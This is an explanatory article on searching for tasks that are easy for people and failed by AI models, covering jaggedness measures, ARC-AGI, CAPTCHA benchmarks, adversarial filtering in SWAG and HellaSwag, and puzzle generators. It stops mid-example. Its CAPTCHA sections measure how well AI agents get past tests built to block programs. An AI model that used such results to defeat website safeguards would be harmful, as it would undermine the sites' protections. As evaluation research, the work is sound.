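# Automated generation of tasks that humans find easy and AI systems fail

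## What counts as easy for people and failed by AI, and how the search for such tasks works

Some tasks are easy for ordinary people, but the strongest AI models still fail them. One task is to look at a picture of coffee mugs and say how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them. A person can find the answer, four, by looking and counting, but models from several competing companies have got it wrong. The question belongs to a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026, described in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). By then, frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) had reached gold-medal level at the world finals of university programming.

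Researchers look for such tasks because they show where a model's ability is uneven, which is usually called jaggedness. Because human ability is uneven too, *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as jagged only to the extent that its strengths and weaknesses differ from typical human ones. This matters to anyone deciding what to hand over to a model, because someone who has watched it solve competition mathematics will expect it to manage tasks that people find easy.

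Morris and colleagues also propose a way to measure it. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation. They then clip extreme values and compute how widely the results spread across all the tasks. A spread of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task. In their worked example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.99 standard deviations above human experts in mathematics and 1.02 below the average person in visual puzzles, a spread of 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the spread is 0.91, mostly because its score on the puzzles improved. The example only illustrates the arithmetic, since two tasks are hardly enough to judge a model. The index also covers only the tasks on its list, so it could fall to zero while models still failed questions that nobody had thought to include and that somebody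 would have to search for.

### What the cost of searching could reveal

François Chollet started ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In December 2024 he proposed that artificial general intelligence will have arrived when creating such tasks "becomes simply impossible". In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) treat this as a working method. They make a new test whenever models catch up with the old one, to try to drive the gap between people and AI toward zero.

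The search should become slow long before it becomes impossible. Suppose models fail one in ten of the questions that any adult can answer. Someone writing everyday questions will then find a failure within the hour. If models fail one in ten thousand, the same person may need months. So when each new task takes more effort to find than the last, it is natural to infer that the unevenness in models' abilities is fading.

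People who build AI tests report that the work is getting harder. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from a research group that tracks AI progress, Greg Burnham recalls that it used to be "too easy to make a benchmark that started at zero". Now it takes more cleverness and more money. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports the same problem and mentions GPQA, a science test that cost a hundred thousand dollars. But most of that money goes toward making the questions difficult, because experts have to write them and other experts have to review them. A question about mugs costs almost nothing to write, but finding one that models fail means discarding all the similar questions they solve. Only the effort spent on that search bears on how uneven AI abilities are.

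Evidence of rising effort is thinner for tasks that people find easy. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google attached a three-week contest to its exam, with $50,000 in prizes for tasks that frontier models still fail. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* recounts that the foundation behind ARC-AGI built a game studio for the third version of its test. Both are consistent with rising effort, but neither measures it, because spending does not show how many attempts to find such tasks failed. The foundation's Gregory Kamradt also gives a different reason for the games, which is that static puzzles cannot test how a system explores and plans.

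The inference is also weak because how hard failures are to find depends on where people look. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, July 2026) tested 17 kinds of visual task, such as following one rope through a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, while the best frontier model scored 10.6%. One good idea had made failures easy to find again. When failures become harder to find, it may only mean that searchers have exhausted the familiar kinds of task.

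Automation makes the cost per failure even harder to interpret, because cheap search can hide the fact that failures are becoming rarer. In an invented example, people write candidates (tasks that nobody has yet checked on models or people) for $10 each, and models fail one in ten, so each failure costs $100. Later, a program writes candidates for ten cents each and models fail one in 500, so each failure costs $50. The price has halved while failures have become fifty times rarer, and anyone who tracked only the price could wrongly conclude that failures had become more common. It helps to also record the failure rate, which is the share of sound candidates that the tested models get wrong. But this rate can mislead too, because a program that generates many variants of one known failure will show a high rate however well models perform in general.

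Nobody seems to have a good measurement of how much AI has reduced the effort this work takes so far. When pressed, Tom Adamczewski, who builds tests at Epoch AI, guessed that it makes him twice as fast.

### Four senses of "easy"

In the simplest sense, a task is easy for people if most of them succeed at it. Kelly and colleagues use this sense when they describe their tasks as ones that a majority of people can complete. That majority can be smaller than expected. Early in 2026, people online shared a question about whether someone who wants a clean car and lives 50 meters from a car wash should walk there or drive. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. For *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, a report for the software company Opper, Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer the question through a survey platform, and 71.5% chose "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich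 had expected.

Other tests require only that some people succeed. In ARC-AGI-2, the second version of Chollet's test, two to ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it. For the third version, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) requires at least two out of ten people to solve a task fully. This standard shows that people can do a task without special training, but not that any given person can. People's average score on ARC-AGI-2 was 66%, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, although the pooled answers of five to ten people contained every correct solution. A model that scored 70% would therefore beat the average person while failing 30% of the "easy" tasks.

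Tasks that people find easy also differ in how long they take. People can count mugs at a glance, but tracing a rope through a tangle takes several seconds because they lose their place and have to look again. Zhang and colleagues say a glance is not enough for tracing, although their three participants got nearly everything right. People also make more mistakes when they hurry. Wunderlich's respondents had two buttons and, as he puts it, "no time to think", so their score of 71.5% may understate how well people do when they stop for a moment.

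The fourth sense of "easy" is the hardest to pin down. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) aimed for tasks that are "easy (albeit tedious) for humans", such as counting how often each of six words occurs in a paragraph of up to 400 words. No single step is hard, but small error rates compound. Somebody who gets each step right 99 times in 100 will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Malek and colleagues give this compounding as one reason why models fail when the paragraphs get longer, but it affects bored people too. A model that miscounts a long text may therefore be showing a weakness that it shares with people, which is the opposite of jaggedness.

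### When a model counts as failing

"Failed by AI" also needs a careful definition, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. Single-try accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right when it answers each one once. Repeated-try accuracy is based on asking each question several times. The strict version counts a question only if every answer is right, which tests reliability, while the lenient version counts it if any answer is right, which measures the model's best performance.

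Results on the car wash question can change when it is repeated. When Wunderlich put it once to each of 53 models, 11 correctly answered "drive". When he put it ten times to each, only five were right every time, and 33 were never right. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single try but failed all ten later ones, while GLM-4.7 failed the single try but then got six out of ten. For models like these, a single answer is close to a coin toss. Other models make the error consistently. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers, and six of the seven models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question.

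The distinction between occasional and consistent failure matters more for strong models. The top five models on Humanity's First Exam score 96% to 98% on a single try, but average 85.8% when they must be right on every repeat and every close variant of a question. A search therefore has to specify which kind of failure counts. Kelly and colleagues accepted a question if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so their rule includes questions that models rarely fail. Requiring failure on every try would yield fewer tasks, but models would fail those tasks more consistently.

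Wunderlich notes that GPT-5, with seven right answers out of ten, did about as well as the public, 71.5% of whom answered correctly. The two figures are hard to compare because GPT-5's reflects inconsistent answers from one system, while the public's reflects disagreement among many people. The public's figure doesn't show whether any one person would answer inconsistently if asked repeatedly.

### The search in five steps

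Whoever does the searching, the work breaks down into the same steps.

1. Produce candidates. People can do this by hand, and often very simply. In a well-known puzzle, 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons live on an island, and whenever two of different colors meet, both take on the third color. Can they all end up the same? They cannot, and the proof takes some thought. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15. Now the purple and yellow ones can pair off and everybody is maroon. Models that handled such puzzles well did poorly on the trivial versions. A machine can take over this step entirely.

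2. Fix the answer. A defective task has a wrong answer key, several defensible answers, no solution, or a difficulty for people that its makers missed. Malek and colleagues mention another puzzle study from 2025 whose critics found unsolvable problems in it. A machine can do this step reliably when the answer follows from the way it built the task, or when a verifier, a program that decides whether an answer is correct, can check it. With an open question in ordinary language, a person or another model has to judge.

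3. Run the models. This is routine work for a machine once somebody has settled how many tries to allow and whether the models may use tools.

4. Discard what the models solve. Keeping only the candidates that a chosen model gets wrong is known as adversarial filtering, and it needs no human hand. It has a nasty side effect. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates are defective, and that models fail one percent of the sound ones. About ten sound tasks survive, along with up to 20 defective ones, because a model that gives a sensible answer to a broken question also gets marked wrong. Two thirds of the harvest is then rubbish. The better the models, the worse this ratio becomes.

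5. Try the rest on people. The people who do this form the human panel, and a task that comes through, sound and failed by the tested models but solved by people, is a confirmed task. Software can recruit the panel, hand out the questions and count the answers. It cannot stand in for the panel without assuming the very thing in question. People also cost more than model calls, which is a good reason to leave them until the pile is small.

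### Three kinds of automation

The oldest approach is the rule-based generator, a program that produces many instances of one kind of task from a rule and random values. One of Zhang and colleagues' generators draws a tangle of closed curves, and the task is to count the separate loops. Because the program drew the loops, the number is already known. An image model then turns the drawing into a realistic scene of ropes on driftwood. Rule-based generators handle the first two steps together, and many have settings for size or length that can postpone saturation, the point at which the best models score so high that a test no longer separates them. But each generator produces only one kind of task, and a person still has to think of it. Burnham sees a similar limit in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems, where the bottleneck is having the idea.

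A language model can supply more variety. The researcher gives it a description of the kind of task and a few examples, and asks for more. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, used this method to expand a small set of expert-written examples into questions that hide an impossibility behind distracting numbers. The categories include carrying water in a slotted spoon and refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Generating a task this way no longer guarantees that its answer is known, so Wu and colleagues used language models to run three further checks, including one for whether the impossibility was still in the text.

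The third approach is a program that searches for a given model's errors, using the model's answers to decide what to try next. This automates capability red-teaming, the deliberate search for things a model cannot do rather than harmful things it can be made to do. Wu and colleagues added such a loop to the language model that wrote their questions. If a strong reasoning model detected the impossibility in a question, a rewriting model hid it better and the question was tested again. If the reasoning model missed it but the wording sounded artificial, the rewriting model made the wording more natural. They then tested 12 models on the 1,145 finished questions, and the best model avoided the trap 54.8% of the time.

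Wu and colleagues caution that this figure is not a failure rate for everyday questions, because they built the set to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are. They also didn't test any of the questions on a human panel. That omission matters more for a program that searches for failures than for one that generates loops, because each rewrite that hides the catch from a model may also hide it from people. Even without such rewriting, more than a quarter of the people who answered the original car wash question wrongly chose to walk.

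## CAPTCHAs: automatic tests meant to pass people and stop programs

Websites have been generating tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines for more than twenty years. A CAPTCHA, short for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", is a small puzzle that visitors must solve before opening an account or posting a comment, to stop programs from doing either thousands of times. Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues illustrate the need in *CAPTCHA* (2003) with a 1999 online poll on the best graduate school in computer science. Students at Carnegie Mellon and MIT wrote programs to vote for their own schools. Each school finished with about 21,000 votes, and no other school reached 1,000.

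Von Ahn and colleagues define a CAPTCHA as a program that can generate and grade tests that most people pass and current programs fail. A test is "(α, β)-human executable" if at least a share α of people each pass it with a probability above β. If α is 0.95 and β is 0.9, for example, at least 95% of people must each have a better than 90% chance of passing. This separates how many people can do a task from how reliably each of them does it, which the survey on the car wash question could not do. They add that such a claim can only be established by trying the test on people, and that the result depends on who they are, since color-blind people may fail a test that relies on colors. Their definition sets no time limit, although they expect slow CAPTCHAs to be useless in practice.

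The requirement on programs is harder to define, because nobody can prove that no program will ever pass. The definition therefore follows cryptography, where the security of a code depends on a problem that experts believe is hard. A test qualifies if any program that passes it more often than some threshold η could also be used to solve a problem that AI researchers agree is hard. Reading distorted words was such a problem in 2003.

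A CAPTCHA's code must also be public, so that only the random numbers behind each puzzle are secret. The program must produce each puzzle together with its answer. This is simple with a distorted word, because the program picks the word before warping the image. It is much harder with a question about whether a paragraph makes sense, because a program that could write sensible paragraphs could probably also recognize them.

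Von Ahn and colleagues argue that a CAPTCHA based on a useful AI problem is beneficial whether or not anyone breaks it. While it holds, websites can tell people from programs, and when someone breaks it, AI has advanced. By the time they published, Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik had written a program that passed Yahoo's distorted-word test about 80% of the time. But breaking a CAPTCHA advances AI only if the program that does it is useful for more than that one test. Von Ahn and colleagues concede that they have no formal proof that this is true for Yahoo's test, though Mori and Malik considered their program a real advance in reading text.

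### From distorted words to picture grids and games

By 2014, automated tools could read distorted text with more than 99% accuracy. Websites switched to photo grids, where visitors pick the squares that show a given object, and later to sliders and small games, such as rotating an object until it points the right way.

Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, measured how people coped with these types. Their figures for programs are out of date because they predate AI models that can operate a web page, but their figures for people are still useful. They first inspected 200 popular websites and found Google's reCAPTCHA on 68, sliders and distorted text on 14 each, and games on nine. They then had 1,000 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each. Half knew the study was about CAPTCHAs, while the other half thought it was about creating accounts.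 A follow-up with another 400 people measured how many gave up.

| Type | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Programs' time (seconds) | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| Picture grid (reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| Picture grid (hCaptcha) | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider (Geetest) | 28–30 | no data | 5.3 | 96% |
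| Game (Arkose Labs) | 18–42 | no data | no data | no data |
| Checkbox (reCAPTCHA) | 3–5 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |

The table's figures for people and programs can't be compared directly, because Searles and colleagues took the figures for programs from earlier papers that used other puzzles. The accuracy figure for distorted text is a proxy that measures how often people who saw the same image typed the same characters. It rises to 73–93% if capitalization is ignored.

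People took roughly twice as long to solve picture grids as distorted text, and longer still to solve some games, with no sign of higher accuracy. Distorted text took hardly longer than the roughly ten seconds measured in a large 2010 study, so the extra time came from the types that replaced it. The checkbox is much faster, but it is barely a task because it relies partly on monitoring how the visitor behaves. Despite the extra time some games took, people rated games and sliders among the types they liked most.

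CAPTCHAs probably take longer in ordinary use than these figures suggest. People who thought they were creating accounts took 27% longer on average than those who knew they were testing CAPTCHAs. In the follow-up, 174 of the 574 people who started gave up. *Dazed & Confused* (2023) followed more than 3,600 users of a university's real account service for 13 months and concluded that websites should retire the version of reCAPTCHA with the checkbox and picture grids.

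### How current models do

Researchers have since turned CAPTCHAs into tests of AI models, often with people solving the same puzzles for comparison. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 225 puzzles of 20 types, such as adding up dice, sliding a piece into place and clicking icons in a given order. It leaves out distorted text and simple picture recognition because even basic models can solve them. People got 93.3% right, while the best agent, a browser-operating program built on OpenAI's o3 model, got 40.0%. Agents saw only one puzzle of each type, so each puzzle was worth about five percentage points of the score.

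*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, September 2026) tested people and models on 4,000 new puzzles of the same 20 types. Two people averaged 94.1%, and three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. These models scored higher than Luo and colleagues' agents partly because they are better, but also because they controlled the pointer directly. The earlier agents used a browser tool that cannot make some of the fine movements the puzzles require, which accounts for some of the 2025 gap between people and models.

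Other groups have designed new puzzles around weaknesses of current models. *Spatial CAPTCHA* (Kharlamova, He and colleagues, 2025) generates seven kinds of spatial puzzle, such as working out what a figure in a scene can see. The best of ten models, OpenAI's o4-mini, got 31.0% right, compared with 21.4% for random guessing. The human pass rate is less certain because the paper gives 89.5% in one table and 99.8% in another. The lower figure comes from a test in which sixty people tried 70 of the puzzles with 30 seconds for each. A puzzle counted as passed if at least two of them chose the right answer so, as with ARC-AGI-2, even this figure doesn't show how often a typical person would succeed.

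Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, report a still wider gap. They devised 27 new families of puzzle that require remembering things between steps, following motion or dragging objects. People solved nearly all of the puzzles, while the agents' scores stayed in single digits. But the main experiments used the same browser tool as Open CaptchaWorld. On one jigsaw, the agent pressed "Submit" without ever trying to drag a piece, which could be a failure to understand the puzzle or to operate the page. Giving agents more time to reason rarely helped.

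The old types have held up much worse. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types, and four of the models read distorted text perfectly. The strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90.0% across all ten. *HLL* then accepted a right answer only if the record of clicks and drags also looked like a proper attempt. On the eight types that allowed this check, Claude's average fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. A check like this may help a website, but it is a poor measure of whether a model can do the task, because it doesn't make the answers any harder to find.

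### Tasks that economists use to make people work

To study how pay affects effort, experimental economists give participants simple, tedious tasks and count the right answers. This only works if participants do the tasks themselves and don't pass them to an AI model. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave eight such tasks to 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and each model attempted each task 20 times.

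Averaged over all the models, accuracy was at least 90% on four tasks: adding three numbers (100%), finding the pair of numbers in a grid that sums to ten (97.6%), decoding letters with a key (94.1%) and continuing a number sequence (90.0%). Accuracy on distorted text was 77.4%. Three tasks remained hard. The models solved 25.0% of small Sudokus, correctly counted the zeros in a table of 150 digits 27.2% of the time, and correctly copied a string of nine slashes, brackets and similar characters 37.0% of the time.

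Those averages overstate how well the three hard tasks stop programs, because they include weak and outdated models. The best model for each task got 85% of the Sudokus, 85% of the counts and 75% of the strings right. The models also had only 2,048 tokens (the word fragments they read and write) for reasoning and answer together, and exceeding that limit counted as an error. This could have greatly lowered the Sudoku scores, since a Sudoku takes many steps. The benchmark also has no human scores, so it isn't evidence that people find these tasks easy. Copying nine characters very likely is easy, but people tend to lose their place in tasks like counting zeros among 150 digits.

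The results also show that tasks that take people more effort are not necessarily harder for machines. Every model in the study could easily add numbers, which is work for people, but most failed to copy odd characters, which takes a person little thought. Belotti and colleagues advise economists to prefer counting and copying tasks when they cannot be sure that a person is doing the work. They also found that newer versions of a model nearly always did better than older ones, so this advice may not hold for future models.

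### Why an endless supply of puzzles was not enough

Making enough puzzles has rarely been difficult, but even an endless supply is useless once programs can solve that kind of puzzle. A program can distort as many words as a website needs, and Liu and colleagues' generators can produce a practically unlimited number of puzzles with known answers. The process is less automatic when an image model draws the pictures. Zhang, Fan and colleagues found that a model asked for dice that add up to 23 could draw dice with a different total, so two of the researchers checked every generated image.

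A website can respond by making the puzzles harder, but this can make them harder for people too. When Searles and colleagues switched hCaptcha from its easy to its difficult setting, people's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 70.6%. Song and colleagues' harder variants lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score to 62.0% on the five puzzle types that had them, partly through tighter tolerances and more confusing pictures. Those results don't include human scores, so they don't show how well people would have done on the same variants.

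Kharlamova and colleagues tried to control the burden on people. They recorded how long people took on sample puzzles and how often they succeeded, and combined the two into a difficulty score. Their generator then searches for settings that should produce a chosen score. They report that models' accuracy falls from 61.4% on easy puzzles to 12.4% on hard ones, while people's accuracy falls only about three points per level. That would suit a CAPTCHA, but the figures don't fit their other results. Nearly half of the puzzles were easy, so a model with those two accuracies would do better overall than the best model's 31.0%, even if it failed every medium puzzle.

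Another option is to require several correct answers in a row. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that this can widen any gap between people and programs. A program that passes one time in ten passes twice in a row only one time in a hundred. The smaller the gap, the more puzzles are needed. If each attempt is independent, a website would need five correct answers in a row to cut the 40.0% agent of 2025 to about a 1% chance of passing, and about 71% of people would pass. Against the best commercial model in CaptchaArena, at 69.2%, it would need 12 in a row, and fewer than half of people would pass. Allowing a few mistakes would let more people pass, but everyone would then have to solve even more puzzles.

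People still invent new kinds of puzzles largely by hand. Liu and colleagues designed their 27 families, tested them on models and people, and kept those that distinguished people from models. Such puzzles may not stop models for long. Open CaptchaWorld's 20 puzzle types include Bingo, in which the solver swaps two squares to complete a line. In May 2025, only two of the nine models tested solved any Bingo puzzles. In February 2026, Liu and colleagues reported that leading models solved 80% to 90% of them on the first try.

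## HellaSwag: wrong answers written by a model and filtered by models

HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark released in 2019, got its difficulty from an automatic search for what models get wrong, whereas CAPTCHA designers choose a kind of puzzle that they expect programs to fail. Each question gives a short scene and four endings, and asks which one came next. In a question from its predecessor, SWAG, a woman sits down at a piano on stage. In the right ending, she nervously sets her fingers on the keys, and in one of the wrong endings, she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. A language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and other models picked out the ones that were hardest to recognize as fake.

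### How adversarial filtering works

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method to solve a problem with wrong answers written by people. People have habits, such as favorite words or a typical length, that a model can learn to use to find the right answer without reading the question. Text from a language model has telltale patterns too, but a program can generate far more endings than it needs and discard those that are easy to detect.

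Each of SWAG's 113,000 questions began with two consecutive captions from a video. The first caption and the subject of the second became the scene, and the rest of the second became the right ending. A small language model then wrote 1,023 other endings. The program assigned nine of these to the question and started a loop:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
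2. Train a classifier on the training questions to tell real endings from generated ones.
3. In the test questions, find generated endings that the classifier rates as less convincing than the real one. Replace up to two per question with endings from the pool that it finds more convincing.
4. Split the questions again and repeat until the classifier does little better than guessing.

The split changes every round, so the loop eventually reaches all the questions. The goal is a set of questions on which the classifier does badly even after training on others of the same kind. In SWAG, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.

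Crowd workers then checked the results. Each worker saw the real ending mixed with five generated ones, rated each ending as likely, unlikely or gibberish, and picked the best two. A question was kept with the real ending as its answer only if that ending made the top two, which happened 73.7% of the time. Generated endings that the worker called gibberish or ranked best were dropped. After the first 1,000 questions, only one worker checked each question. The whole set cost $23,000, or about 20 cents per question.

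On a sample of 100 questions, individual workers got 82.8% right and a majority vote of five got 88%. The best model got 59.2% on the test set.

### Why SWAG lasted two months

In October 2018, two months after SWAG appeared, Google released a language model called BERT. *BERT* (2018) reports that the larger version of the model, trained further on SWAG's questions, beat the best model in the original SWAG paper by 27.1 percentage points. It scored about 86%, almost as high as people.

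In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) examined whether BERT had learned common sense. When they deleted the scenes and left only the endings, its accuracy on SWAG fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also scrambled the words within each ending, it still got 60.4%, slightly more than the best model in the SWAG paper had scored on the intact questions. BERT had mostly learned to recognize machine-written text. SWAG's filter had missed patterns that BERT could find because it combined four simple classifiers that used features such as length and word choice.

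A stronger filter alone would not have fixed this. When Zellers and colleagues used BERT to filter endings from SWAG's old generator, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, because too few endings were good enough to fool it. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, accuracy fell below 30%. They therefore used GPT to generate HellaSwag's wrong endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them.

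Zellers and colleagues also added scenes from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles, and had to choose a length for the endings. Longer endings give a generator more chances to write something absurd, which helps both people and the filter detect false endings. After filtering, BERT scored about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. The researchers chose two sentences, which they called a "Goldilocks zone" because the false endings were mostly nonsense to people but models often failed to detect them.

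### HellaSwag's scores at release and after

When HellaSwag came out in May 2019, people scored 95.6% and the best model, BERT, scored 47.3%. Guessing would score 25%. Zellers and colleagues estimated from the trend at the time that reaching human-level performance would take a billion hours on a single graphics processor, or more than 100,000 years, unless methods improved.

Models improved quickly on HellaSwag. Zellers and colleagues' leaderboard lists Facebook's RoBERTa, a more thoroughly trained relative of BERT, at 85.2% in July 2019. Progress then slowed, but GPT-4 reached 95.3% in March 2023, almost matching human accuracy.

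Zellers and colleagues had expected this and proposed repeating the loop with the best new generator and filter each time models caught up. But the method needs a generator that makes mistakes people notice, so new rounds become harder to produce as models improve. If a model that simply continues a scene nearly always writes something sensible, it supplies few wrong answers to filter.

### What the filter selects for

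The main objection to adversarial filtering is that an ending labeled false can survive for reasons unrelated to common sense. It may fool the filtering model because of a quirk in that model, or the label may be wrong.

Zellers and colleagues tested how much the choice of filter matters by filtering WikiHow questions with the smaller version of BERT and giving them to the larger one, which has three times as many parameters. The larger version scored 63%, compared with about 41% on questions it had filtered itself. They stressed that 63% was still far from solving the task. But the gap between the two scores, like RoBERTa's rapid success, suggests that much of the difficulty was specific to the filter. Models unrelated to BERT also did badly on HellaSwag at release, which is evidence against this explanation, though most of them were weaker models.

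Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem with 18 filter models and four existing language tests. They used a later variant of the method, which removes whole questions that the filter model answers easily. Stronger filters made the tests harder for nearly all models. On one test, most models had scored between 80% and 90%, but after filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. So filtering does find questions that are difficult for models in general, but it lowered the scores of the filter model and its close relatives most, and the ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Some of those changes may be noise, since the filtered scores were so close that a few answers could change the order.

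Phang and colleagues also found that filtering favored questions on which human annotators disagreed. Such disagreement can be legitimate, but it can also come from defective questions, which filtering tends to keep along with the hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this tendency in ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, using 50,000 images that people had since relabeled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of these images overall, but for 61% of those that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. *SABRE* (2026), which describes a current system for testing models on images, therefore requires people to verify every question that its filter keeps.

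*What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) argues that researchers should avoid the method altogether and instead fix the faults of ordinary tests, for example by making sure the questions are valid and the labels consistent.

### The 2025 audit

In *What the HellaSwag?* (2025), Chizhov, Nee and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for defects in the 10,042 questions that most people use to test models. About a third of these questions come from video captions and the rest from WikiHow. A question can have several defects.

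| Defect | All questions | Video captions | WikiHow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical scene | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Ungrammatical wrong ending | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Other endings as good as the official one | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |
| Ungrammatical official ending | 6.1% | 11.7% | 3.4% |
| No plausible ending | 4.1% | 10.0% | 1.2% |
| Wrong official answer | 3.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

Filtering does not explain all of these defects. The video scenes came from captions in an existing dataset and GPT wrote only the false endings, so Chizhov and colleagues are mistaken in attributing the scenes' bad grammar to GPT. Questions with several good endings are the defect that filtering would be expected to produce, because a classifier cannot recognize a perfectly good ending as false.

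The 21.1% figure for such questions is uncertain. When Chizhov and colleagues later asked two people to label 100 questions, the two labelers' lists of acceptable alternatives overlapped by only 7%, and the researchers dropped this category from further analysis as too subjective. The 3.7% figure for wrong answers could be too low, because Claude was given the official answer, which may have biased its labels toward agreement.

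Other checks, using different definitions of a fault, also found many. In 2023, workers for the data-labeling company Surge AI found errors in 107 of 300 sampled questions. They counted a question as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the official one, or if they could rule out a wrong ending without reading the scene. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to apply 19 rules for writing exam questions and found that every HellaSwag question broke at least two. Some of those rules concern style, so this doesn't mean every question is unusable.

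Chizhov and colleagues also repeated the test that had revealed SWAG's flaw, removing the scene from each question. Models gave the same answer as before 68% of the time on average. Qwen 2.5 32B, one of the larger models, picked the right ending for about 70% of the questions without the scene, not far below BERT's 74.8% on SWAG. Memorization alone can't explain this, because many of the unchanged answers were wrong. HellaSwag had removed the patterns that BERT could detect in 2019, but later models could find others.

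GoldenSwag, the audit's cleaned version of HellaSwag, keeps 1,525 questions, or 15.2% of the original. Chizhov and colleagues removed questions with the defects in the table, questions whose endings differed too much in length, and questions that at least seven of ten models could answer without the scene. At least nine in ten of the remaining questions must come from WikiHow, since the grammar rule alone eliminated nearly all the video questions. Larger models scored higher on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, even though the cleaning removed many questions with shortcuts. This suggests that defects caused a good part of these models' apparent failures on HellaSwag.

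### A question about lacrosse

One of the questions that Surge AI published shows how this happens. Men are playing lacrosse in a large green field while people watch, and the task is to say what the men do next. One ending has them holding T-shirts, in a garbled sentence. In another they give interviews at a podium, where a gymnast holds the microphone. Both are easy to reject, which leaves two:

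- The men "are running side to side of the ield playing lacrosse trying to score".
- The men "are in a field running around playing lacrosse".

The official answer is the one with the typo because that caption really came next, but nothing in the scene makes it the better choice. A model with a perfect understanding of the scene could only guess between the two, and would be wrong if it favored correct spelling. Another model might be right because it has learned how people type video captions, even with no knowledge of lacrosse, so neither a right nor a wrong answer is evidence about common sense.

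The loop replaces generated endings that a classifier rates as less convincing than the real one. The rival ending describes lacrosse players playing lacrosse, which is entirely convincing, so it did not meet the criterion for removal.

### What the human check caught and missed

The best defense of HellaSwag is that people also checked the filtered questions. After filtering, people answered only 60% of the video questions correctly, so many of the endings that fooled BERT also fooled people. Over several rounds, Zellers and colleagues had workers compare the real ending with five generated ones, then replaced the generated endings that workers found realistic. They kept the 70,000 questions on which workers agreed most with the official answer. People's score on the video questions rose to 94%. BERT's score also rose, from 25.5% to 51.7% on the final test, which suggests that many of its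 earlier errors had been reasonable answers.

Human checks after filtering can work well. ImageNet-A started with photos that a classifier had misclassified, from which people selected clear pictures of single objects. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-Hard also used a filter and removed 2,280 images with debatable labels, but 32% of the images it took from ImageNet still have no correct label.

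HellaSwag asked workers which ending was best. A question can pass that check even if its scene is badly written or another ending is nearly as good. The check also did not show whether the answer could be found without the scene. Zellers and colleagues excluded workers who tended to prefer generated endings, which would have removed careless workers but also some who had correctly noticed that a generated ending was better.

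The human score of 95.6% comes from majority votes of five workers on a sample of 400 questions, so it overstates how often one person would agree with the official answer. The two people who labeled 100 questions for Chizhov and colleagues chose the same best ending on only 86 of them, so at least one of them disagreed with the official answer on each of the other 14.

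## Puzzle generators with adjustable difficulty

HellaSwag needed people to check its questions because its method didn't guarantee that the official ending was the only good one. For some kinds of puzzle, a rule-based generator can guarantee a single correct answer.

### How a generator works

Most generators combine a template for the text, random values to fill it, a size setting, a solver that works out the answer and a verifier that grades replies. This small example writes word problems about apples:

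```
generate(n):
    give Ana, Ben and Cleo 5 to 9 apples each, at random
    text = a sentence stating the three amounts
    repeat n times:
        GIVER = a random person with at least one apple
        TAKER = a random other person
        K     = a random number from 1 to GIVER's total
        move K apples from GIVER to TAKER
        add "GIVER gives TAKER K." to text
    PERSON = Ana, Ben or Cleo, at random
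    add "How many apples does PERSON have now?" to text
    return text and PERSON's total

verify(reply, answer):
    return whether the last number in reply equals answer
```

The setting n controls the length of the problem. The solver is the line that moves the apples, which keeps everyone's total correct as the text grows. Two instances might look like this:

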